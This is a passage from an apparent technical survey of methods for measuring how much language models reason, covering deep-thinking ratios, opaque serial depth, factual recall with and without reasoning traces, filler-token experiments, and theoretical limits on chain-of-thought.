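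Other ways of defining and reading the settling point give different results. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) counts a token as settled once the top prediction matches the final one and stays the same through the remaining layers. By that definition, the share of tokens that settle in the last quarter of the layers ranges from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. This gap is more likely to come from differences in how the models' layers are arranged than from one model reasoning that much more than the other.

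The logit lens can also make a prediction seem to form later than it does. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the plain lens, in a 12-layer model, with a version that uses a separately trained conversion for each layer. After the eighth layer, the plain lens predicted the next token correctly 17.0% of the time and the trained version 24.6%.

### Whether the deep-thinking ratio measures effort

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high effort, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The four benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Each variant answered every question 25 times. For each variant and benchmark, they sorted the answers into five bins by deep-thinking ratio and calculated the correlation between the ratio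 and accuracy across the bins. They did the same for token count.

Across the 32 combinations, the correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687 for the ratio, −0.594 for token count, and 0.605 for the best of four measures of the model's confidence.

These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because each is based on only five points and averaging within bins removes most of the scatter between individual answers. Even with a correlation of 0.9 across bins, predictions for individual answers could be poor. If the bins mix different questions, some of the correlation may also come from question difficulty.

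The ratio should be compared with brevity, which is just token count with the sign reversed. Brevity's average correlation with accuracy is 0.594, not far below the ratio's 0.687, and brevity was the better predictor in 12 of the 32 combinations. The ratio had a negative correlation in two combinations, and the lower was −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on AIME 2024. It would help to know whether the ratio still predicts accuracy among answers of similar length, which Furuya and Tanimura checked for their own measure.

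The result also depends on the choice of distance measure. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025 fell from 0.869 to −0.698. They attribute this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence being unstable when early layers spread their probability over many tokens.

The ratio could correlate perfectly with accuracy and still not measure effort. Correct traces may contain a larger share of equations and less hesitant prose, and the tokens in equations tend to settle late. For one AIME 2025 geometry problem, a correct answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while an incorrect one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. That is about 710 deep-thinking tokens in the correct answer and 3,850 in the incorrect one. If each such token represents extra effort, the incorrect answer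 involved over five times as much despite its lower ratio.

Changing the effort setting causes the same problem. GPT-OSS-120B had a lower ratio but higher accuracy at higher effort on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens, each needing less late revision, and they warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or modes. The ratio therefore can't confirm that a model reasoned more in a long condition than in a short one.

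The ratio may still help in choosing among answers produced under one setting. Think@n, a sampling method from the same paper, uses it this way with 48 attempts per question. It generates the first 50 tokens of each attempt, calculates the ratio on those tokens, drops the half with the lower ratios, finishes the rest and takes a majority vote.

On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort scored 94.7% with Think@n and 92.7% with a vote over all 48 attempts. Think@n used 155,400 tokens per question, compared with 307,600 for the full vote. Across four benchmarks and two models, Think@n was always at least as accurate as the full vote and used about half as many tokens.

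Dropping any 24 attempts would save nearly as much, so only the accuracy can be credited to the ratio. On a 30-question test, 2 percentage points is less than one question. A vote over the half of the attempts with the highest confidence scores used about the same compute and reached 87.3% on AIME 2025, but beat Think@n on GPQA-Diamond, by 76.0% to 74.7%. Oddly, using 50 tokens worked slightly better than using 500 or 2,000. A model has hardly begun a competition problem after 50 tokens, so the ratio may reflect how the trace opens, which already predicts length.

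Computing the ratio requires the model's internal numbers at every layer for every token. For closed models, only the developer can do it.

### Opaque serial depth

A model's architecture limits what it can compute in an answer-only test. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this limit as the longest chain of computation that does not pass through readable text. The paper measures the chain's length in elementary operations because it is not always clear what counts as one layer.

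Depth is the number of steps on the longest path through the network when it is broken down into operations on at most two numbers. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding 1,000 numbers takes ten. Each written token ends one path and starts another. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the depth ranges from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest.

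Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard Transformer with L layers, d numbers per token in each layer and an input of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and an input of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160 steps. Doubling the input length adds only 60 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. The two papers allow different elementary operations, so their figures aren't comparable.

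For a model that reasons in text, the opaque serial depth of a whole run is the depth of a single forward pass, so it is almost the same in the short and long conditions. It changes when the architecture lets information bypass the text. Running all the layers k times per token multiplies the depth by k. Meta's COCONUT feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of writing a word, so 1,000 such steps multiply the depth by 1,000.

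Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing, and a model may do far less. Copying a word and multiplying two numbers have the same depth, because the same network performs both. Training can also teach a model to do several reasoning steps in one forward pass, which changes what it can do without writing but leaves the depth unchanged. The calculated figures are upper bounds on the depth, since nobody can search every equivalent circuit for a shorter path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program to automate the calculation, and its results are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. The depth also depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count ordinary reasoning text as readable even if training has made it garbled.

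Measuring depth mainly helps testers compare answer-only scores across models. If a newer model does better without reasoning, one possible cause is a deeper network. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with text reasoning above 17,000 on their scale, and little growth in recent years. The evidence for closed models is only indirect. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues point out that earlier OpenAI models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They recommend reporting depth alongside tests of what a model can do without a reasoning trace, because neither can replace the other.

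### Which measure to use

| Purpose | Measure | Access needed | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the long condition reasoned more than the short one | Tokens generated | The developer's token counts | Includes repetition, and differs between model families |
| Estimate how much reasoning a question needs | Shortest length at which the model is right in most attempts | Many samples per question at different lengths | A single short success may be a guess |
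| Find how much of a trace came after the answer settled | Truncation test | Ability to cut a trace and force an answer | Later text may still have been a useful check |
| Choose among several answers produced under one setting | Deep-thinking ratio | Internal numbers from every layer | Falls at higher effort, and not comparable between models |
| Judge how much a model could compute without writing | Opaque serial depth | Details of the architecture | A ceiling that is the same for every task |

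## Testing factual recall with and without reasoning

A question such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" takes one step to answer, which is recalling the name of the club, the Boardwalk in Manchester. Extra reasoning often turns a wrong answer to such a question into a right one, even though there are no intermediate steps to work out. Some of the wrong answers a model gives when it reasons less must therefore involve facts that it holds but fails to produce. A tester who counts all of these wrong answers as gaps in the model's knowledge will underestimate how much it knows.

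### Telling a missing fact from an inaccessible one

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases without looking inside the model. They call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in a setting close to its training text. Their facts come from Wikipedia, which developers very probably train on. The model sees an article's text up to the answer, then either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the text names three founders and stops at "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson.

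Knowing a fact is a stricter standard, tested with four questions that the model answers without the article. Two direct questions ask for the same answer as before (who was the bassist?), one in wording close to the article and one in everyday wording. Two reverse questions give the bassist and ask for the band.

The model answers every question eight times, and a second model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or other. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

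g = c / (c + i)

so partial and unclear answers drop out. The model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes any of the two tasks that include the article text, and it knows the fact if it passes all four of the questions that don't. Reasoning stays off in the encoding tasks, because with a trace the model might derive an answer it had never stored. The four knowledge questions run once with reasoning off and once with it on. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

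| Profile | Encoded? | Known with reasoning off? | Known with reasoning on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In less than 0.5% of cases, a model knows a fact directly but passes neither encoding task. Calderon and colleagues exclude these cases as probable noise.

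Take an invented fact, that the engineer Edda Voss designed the Tarn Valley Railway, and suppose a model gives these answers:

| Question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the article's sentence | 7 right, 1 wrong: 0.88 | Not run |
| Question after the article text | 4 right, 4 wrong: 0.50 | Not run |
| Direct, article wording | 6 right, 2 wrong: 0.75 | 8 right: 1.00 |
| Direct, everyday wording | 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 partial: 0.83 | 7 right, 1 wrong: 0.88 |
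| Reverse, article wording | 4 right, 4 wrong: 0.50 | 6 right, 2 wrong: 0.75 |
| Reverse, everyday wording | 2 right, 6 wrong: 0.25 | 5 right, 3 wrong: 0.63 |

The completion task alone is enough to count the fact as encoded. With reasoning off, the model fails both reverse questions, because a score of 0.50 is not above the threshold, so it cannot recall the fact directly. With reasoning on, it passes all four questions, so the fact's profile is "recall with thinking".

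If one answer to the last question had been different, the grade would have been 0.50 and the profile would have been a recall failure. A model that gets a question right 60% of the time will fail the threshold in about 41% of eight-answer tests. The profile of any single fact is therefore unreliable, but the errors largely average out over many facts. Calderon and colleagues estimate that with eight answers, the share of facts passing a given question is accurate to within about half a percentage point.

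### What the strongest models store and fail to recall

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each (the six above and four multiple-choice versions). Calderon and colleagues ran it on 13 models and graded more than four million answers. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the models. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of facts recovered by reasoning among those the model had encoded but did not recall directly.

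| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding | Recovered by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 | 21% |
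| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 | 4% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they missed without it. The two Gemma models recovered less, possibly in part because they were not trained to reason and did so only because they were prompted to.

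The gap between encoding and recall comes partly from how the two are defined. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the article text, and the results are independent. It will pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time but all of four questions only 66% of the time, a gap of 33 points even though the questions are equally difficult. Results on real questions about the same fact are far from independent, so the true distortion is smaller.

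A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which have the same answer as the encoding tasks. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts, compared with about 65% for all four questions. Excluding the reverse questions therefore removes roughly half of its recall failures, so the recall problem looks real but smaller than in the headline result.

The article text might also help a model guess the answers. Calderon and colleagues tried to pick answers that were hard to guess from the text, and Gemma 3 1B failed to encode 85% of the facts, which shows that the text doesn't simply reveal the answers. A stronger model could still guess more answers from the same clues.

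The difference between storage and access is clearest for rare facts. The study compares facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Reasoning added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the recall gap to 12.5 points.

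Reverse questions follow a similar pattern. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a failure called the reversal curse. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed the reverse questions for 74% of its encoded facts, 9 points below its score on the direct ones. Reasoning cut the difference to 2 points. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. The models could evidently recognise answers that they couldn't produce, although a model can also succeed on a four-option question by ruling out the wrong answers.

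WikiProfile covers only facts from Wikipedia, which are fairly prominent even when few people read the page. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds a harder limit on recall of scholarly references. Across 16 models from four families, recall quality rose with model size and with how often the topic appears in training data, and these two factors together explained about 60% of the variation. The paper attributes the failures to limited storage capacity. Both accounts can be right, since a model may store nearly all of Wikipedia but not an obscure citation.

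Whether a model has lost knowledge or only stopped producing it matters for restoration. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model on a specialist subject cut its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions answered without documents, from 65.03 to 43.95. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MedMCQA, held steady or rose slightly. These results make it less likely that the training erased a third of what the model knew, as the TriviaQA score alone might suggest. But the tests use different questions, so they can't show that the model still recognises the particular answers it stopped giving. Applying the WikiProfile method before and after the training would test that directly.

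The encoding tasks need reasoning switched off, which two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, don't allow. On models that do allow it, the tester should also prompt for the answer alone, as in the WikiProfile prompts. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that six models with reasoning switched off wrote out more reasoning before answering open-ended questions than yes-or-no or multiple-choice ones. Recall questions are open-ended, so a tester who only switches reasoning off may be comparing recall with reasoning to multiple-choice recognition without it.

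### Why extra tokens help with one-step facts

To look for the cause, Gekhman and colleagues changed what the reasoning trace contained. They used two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified has varied, difficult questions, about 90% of which need only one step. EntityQuestions uses fixed templates, such as "Who is the author of [X]?", and the researchers kept four question types with many possible answers.

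Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B each answered every question up to 100 times with reasoning off and on. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, often by more at high k than at k = 1. On SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score at some values of k. Questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning gained no more than simple ones, so breaking a question into parts can't be the main benefit, though there were few such questions and the estimates for them are imprecise.

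To sum up each pair of curves in one number, the paper uses a weighted average of the relative gain:

Ω = Σ k × (on_k − off_k) / off_k ÷ Σ k, for k from 1 to 100

Here on_k and off_k are pass@k with reasoning on and off. If pass@k rises from 0.40 to 0.50 at every k, Ω is 0.25. The weights heavily favour large k, with about half the total weight on k above 70 and one part in 5,050 on k = 1. Ω therefore measures whether the model can get the right answer at least once in many attempts, and barely depends on how often a single reply is right.

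The next experiment tested whether the extra computation helps even when the added text contains no useful information. The researchers replaced each of Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 0.206 with reasoning off to 0.262 with filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

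The filler gives the model's layers more positions at which to process the question before the answer begins. The model can't use it to store intermediate results in words, because the filler text is fixed in advance. Like a longer question, the filler also doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

Part of that improvement might come from the reasoning mode rather than the computation. If Gemini's training contained more examples with reasoning than without, the model could answer better whenever a reasoning block is present. To control for this, the researchers compared the long filler with a block that contained "Let me think." only once. Both versions ran in reasoning mode with no useful content in the block, and only the length differed. The long filler did consistently better on both question sets, so length has an effect of its own. The same control is useful for other comparisons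 between modes of a hybrid model.

In one of the paper's examples, the model had to give the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 with reasoning off and was still wrong with one filler sentence. It gave the correct year, 2018, with the full filler and also with real reasoning, although the reasoning trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't run.

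On SimpleQA-Verified, Ω rose with small fluctuations as filler increased to about 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Ω depends mostly on results at large k, so the best filler length for a single answer could be different.

No amount of filler matched full reasoning, so the researchers examined the reasoning traces, which contained few logical steps but many related facts. They used a model to extract the facts and remove any that repeated the question or stated its answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash then answered again with reasoning off and the remaining facts in its prompt. To control for the longer prompt, the researchers did another run that replaced the facts with a meaningless sentence repeated to a similar length.

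The facts raised pass@k well above the control and provided most of the improvement that full reasoning did. When the researchers put the list in the reasoning block instead, the model did even better, and on EntityQuestions it matched full reasoning with far fewer tokens. They use the term "factual priming" to mean that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall.

For example, the model correctly named the tenth King of Nepal with reasoning off when it was given a list of only the earlier kings. Given meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh. Because a list of kings comes close to containing the answer, the researchers also tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer in any context. Performance fell but stayed considerably above the control.

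### How much of the gain comes from filler

The published numbers suggest that filler explains most of the gain in single answers, but they don't show that it explains less of the gain in pass@k. The comparison for single answers needs some care because the results cover slightly different questions. Gekhman and colleagues report accuracy with full reasoning in a separate analysis, which drops questions that lacked certain kinds of trace. That analysis covers 975 of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions and 961 of the 1,000 from EntityQuestions, while the filler results cover all 1,000 in each set.

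The missing questions are few enough to put limits on the answer. Full reasoning must have scored somewhere between 0% and 100% on them, which gives a range for the whole set:

| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Full reasoning, reduced set | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Full reasoning, possible range for all 1,000 | 27.2–29.7% | 54.7–58.6% |
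| Filler's share of the gain | 62–85% | 75–108% |

A share above 100% would mean that filler did slightly better than real reasoning. Regardless of what happened on the missing questions, filler produced more than half of the single-answer gain on both sets for this model. That gain may not come from extra computation, because the filler run also benefits from any preference for reasoning mode. Separating the two effects requires the accuracy of the one-sentence control, which the paper shows only in a graph.

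The second half of the conclusion, that content probably matters more when the model has many attempts, rests on the pass@k curves. Filler stays below full reasoning, and the supplied facts recover most of the difference. But the paper reports these results only as graphs, without the numbers needed to calculate filler's share. Both halves of the conclusion concern only Gemini-2.5-Flash, the one model used in the controlled experiments.

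### Why earlier filler experiments failed

The result would have been surprising a few years earlier. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reviews the earlier work. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's reasoning with rows of dots and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small Transformers can learn to use such dots, but only if they are trained specifically to do so. Goyal and colleagues got gains from a pause token when they included it from the start of training, and mixed results when they introduced it later. Greenblatt then found that recent models benefit without any special training. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34%.

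Brauer and colleagues found the same in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", filler such as dots or counting raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The filler had to come between the question and the answer, and scrambled sequences helped about 10 points less than ordered ones. As in Gekhman's experiments, the benefit levelled off and then shrank when the filler was very long. Neither model had been trained with reinforcement learning for long reasoning, so the effect doesn't require that training. Being large doesn't guarantee the effect, since Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

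These tasks require a calculation as well as recall, so they are weaker evidence about recall. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts incorrectly, Brauer and colleagues could still read both facts from its internal state at the filler positions. In those cases, the model had retrieved the facts but failed at the addition.

### Default reasoning is not the best reasoning for recall

Reasoning models have been rewarded mostly for mathematics and programming during training, so they may not have learned to recall related facts when answering a question, even if this helps. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested whether the reasoning habits these models learned suit factual recall. They compared an empty reasoning block, ordinary reasoning, and ordinary reasoning with "think step-by-step" added to the prompt. The recall tests were TriviaQA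 and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. On both tests, another model extracted a single answer from each reply, and the scorer checked whether it contained the reference answer. The table shows the results for two of their four models.

| Model | Test | Empty block | Default reasoning | With the added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
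| GPT-OSS-20B | Natural Questions | 24.6% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH | 25.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | TriviaQA | Not run | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Natural Questions | Not run | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | MATH | Not run | 90.4% | 91.6% |

The phrase improved recall for all four models, by 0.8 points on average. It slightly lowered the scores of three of them on MATH, a set of competition problems. Ma and Hewitt conclude that models already reason roughly as well as they can on mathematics but not on recall. GPT-5.2 fits this conclusion less well, since it gained 1.2 points on MATH, at least as much as on either recall test. The safest reading is that models could recall slightly more than they do with default reasoning, and that adding the phrase achieves a small part of that improvement.

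Ma and Hewitt recovered more correct answers by training GPT-OSS-20B further, using reinforcement learning on TriviaQA with a reward that depended on the final answer and its format. TriviaQA accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Under strict matching it rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that gain probably came from the model learning to reply with just the answer, which increased the reward. Accuracy on Natural Questions, which was not in the training, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. On SimpleQA, the larger set from which SimpleQA-Verified was drawn, the change from 3.5% to 4.1% was too small to distinguish from chance.

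The reward scored the model's own answers without showing it the correct ones, so most of the improvement probably came from better access to facts it already had. A model trained directly on the correct answers, with a stock phrase in place of reasoning, found only about 26% of TriviaQA answers. It is less clear what the reinforcement learning changed. The traces grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average and, as Ma and Hewitt acknowledge, didn't look consistently better. Often the trained model just stated the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to a Pakistani writer called Abdul Hamid, while the trained one wrote only "Answer: Rudyard Kipling".

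### Recall or guessing

Guessing could explain many of these results without any recall. A reasoning trace lets the model consider several candidates, and over many attempts one of them will be right. A lucky guess becomes more likely as k increases. A model that picked at random from ten plausible years would almost certainly hit the right one within 100 attempts, so success on the Pennington question at pass@100 is very weak evidence of recall. Guessing is less of a problem in EntityQuestions because its answer spaces are large, and a random author or spouse is almost never correct.

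A better test of whether reasoning helps a model recall facts is how consistently it answers correctly. If reasoning only made the model's guesses more varied, the chance of getting at least one of eight answers right would rise, but the chance of getting seven right would not. Calderon and colleagues found that both rose in the GPT-5 models and nearly all the Gemini models they tested. In the larger Gemma 3 models, prompted to reason step by step, the first rose and the second fell, as expected if reasoning only varied the guesses. So reasoning may do no more than vary the guesses of small models prompted to reason, but may improve recall in models trained to reason.

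A model might also infer the answer from other things it knows, for instance by choosing the Boardwalk because it was a well-known Manchester club. That should work to some extent even for facts it never encoded. Reasoning did help models answer some of these correctly, but at most a fifth, compared with 40% to 65% of the encoded ones. Calderon and colleagues point out that the comparison is imperfect, because a model that never stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

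Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied factual recall without using reasoning. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. Across 16 open-weight models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers have at least two tokens. A wrong but plausible first token lowered accuracy, and a generic opening made no difference.

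The first token gives away part of the answer, and a model could guess the rest. To test for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct openings with incorrect ones of the same answer type that the model had considered equally likely. The models continued the correct openings with more confidence, which suggests that they recognised them. Most of the errors that the first token fixed were also fixed by reasoning in at least some attempts. Two different methods therefore recover many of the same facts, which would be unlikely if both worked by guessing.

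Testers can easily add the method to a recall study if the interface lets them write the start of the reply. It can't measure ordinary performance, because the tester must already have the correct answer.

### False facts in the trace

A drawback of factual priming is that the model may recall the related facts wrongly. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

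Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which would create a gap in accuracy even if the false facts didn't cause the wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces with and without false facts for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them and fitted a line, whose slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. A slope below 1 suggests that false facts lower accuracy.

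This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a slope somewhat below 1 could appear even if there were no effect. A point can be based on as few as ten traces, which makes its position uncertain, and random error along the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. The average difference in accuracy within questions would be more convincing. The most direct test would be to insert a false fact into a trace and let the model continue.

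In a simulation, selecting reasoning traces by the facts they recalled modestly improved accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified. Using only traces that recalled facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, and using only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. The second method uses web search to check the facts, so it would introduce outside information into a test of parametric knowledge.

### More reasoning can mean more wrong answers

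Several studies find that reasoning makes models state more falsehoods. In the largest considered here, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models at several reasoning lengths on three sets of factual questions. They prompted most of the models to say "I don't know" when unsure. Accuracy hardly changed for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting for almost no gain. But the share of questions answered wrongly often rose. On SimpleQA, it rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini.

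This is consistent with the finding that reasoning helps recall, because the studies made different comparisons. Gekhman and colleagues tested models with and without reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning. They also say that reasoning can still beat no reasoning, but that the gains level off as it gets longer. For the Gemini 2.5 models, accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points as the budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, partly because the smallest budgets cut the reasoning off, and then stayed level at 2,048. A recall study therefore needs short and moderate reasoning conditions, and a very long one would add less.

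The extra wrong answers came mostly from questions that the model had previously declined to answer. When gpt-oss-20b moved to a higher effort setting, 95% of its new errors on SimpleQA were on such questions. Some models made fewer errors with more reasoning. For Grok-3 mini, 93.1% of the errors that disappeared were replaced by declining to answer rather than by correct answers. In both cases, reasoning changed how often the model attempted an answer more than it changed what the model could recall.

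Accuracy on its own hides this. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two conditions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short condition | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Long condition | 43 | 39 | 18 | 48% |

Accuracy rises by three points, but the model attempts 22 more questions and its answers become much less reliable. Three extra correct answers in 22 attempts could easily be guesses. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting right, wrong and declined answers together. A tester who wants to measure recall alone can also tell the model to answer every question in both conditions.

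Reasoning also overturns some correct answers, so willingness doesn't fully explain its effect. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA with and without reasoning. With the 8B model, reasoning corrected wrong answers on 11.74% of the questions and made correct answers wrong on 7.50%, for a net gain of about 4 points. The figures for the largest model were similar, at 10.22% and 6.27%. When reasoning made a correct answer wrong, the trace often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure". Some of these changes will be random variation, so a tester should sample each question several times before attributing them to reasoning.

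The long traces in Zhao's study suggest how a model can become confident in a false answer. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended fairly sure of that wrong year. On SimpleQA, the wrong final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort, where the model kept returning to it for the rest of the longer trace.

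Other evidence is mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks questions beyond what models know, reports more false answers from reasoning models than from ordinary ones. But those models also differ in training, and giving the same model a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares modes within a model family, but it supplies the model with a small artificial world, so it doesn't measure recall. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of false statements rose from 20.1% to 25.2% for cause and effect and fell from 3.7% to 1.7% for information it could read directly.

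There is also a limit that no amount of reasoning can pass. Zhao and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can infer from anything else. If A is the correct answer to a question c, p the trained model and R its final reply, then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; p | c)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. A reply can't carry more information about the answer than the weights do. If the weights carry none and there are 1,000 equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality puts the error rate at 90% or more, however long the trace. (Pure guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is loose.)

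The facts that reasoning recovers in WikiProfile are already in the model's weights. Reasoning cannot supply facts that are missing from the weights, so the model needs another source for them. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions about information that is hard to find. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

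## Testing multi-step problems at different reasoning lengths

In a multi-step problem, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so a model that answers immediately has to compute the whole chain within its layers. Theorists have proved limits on what models can compute this way, but those limits concern problems of unlimited size. Testers therefore also need to measure what real models can do without writing out intermediate steps.

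### What theory says about written steps

Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups, and someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 4, then 1 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 3. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap gets 4, 1, 1 and 3. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the latest swap, so no step gets harder as the sequence grows.

A model that answers immediately could use fewer layers than there are swaps. It could combine the first two swaps into one rearrangement and, in parallel, the next two, and then combine the results. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. Longer sequences need more rounds, but the number of layers is fixed, so this method fails at some length. Most complexity theorists expect that no other method avoids this problem, but this hasn't been proved.

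The table shows more general results on how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of written steps. They come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) and an overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The length of the input is n.

| Reasoning tokens before the answer | What an idealised Transformer can compute |
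|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of stages can solve if each gate can count its active inputs |
| In proportion to log n | Only problems that need a working memory in proportion to log n, a class fairly close to TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | Every task for a machine with a fixed number of internal states, including swap tracking, but nothing that needs a memory out of proportion to the input |
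| Polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

A reasoning trace that grows linearly with the number of swaps is long enough for tracking them, but one that grows only logarithmically probably isn't.

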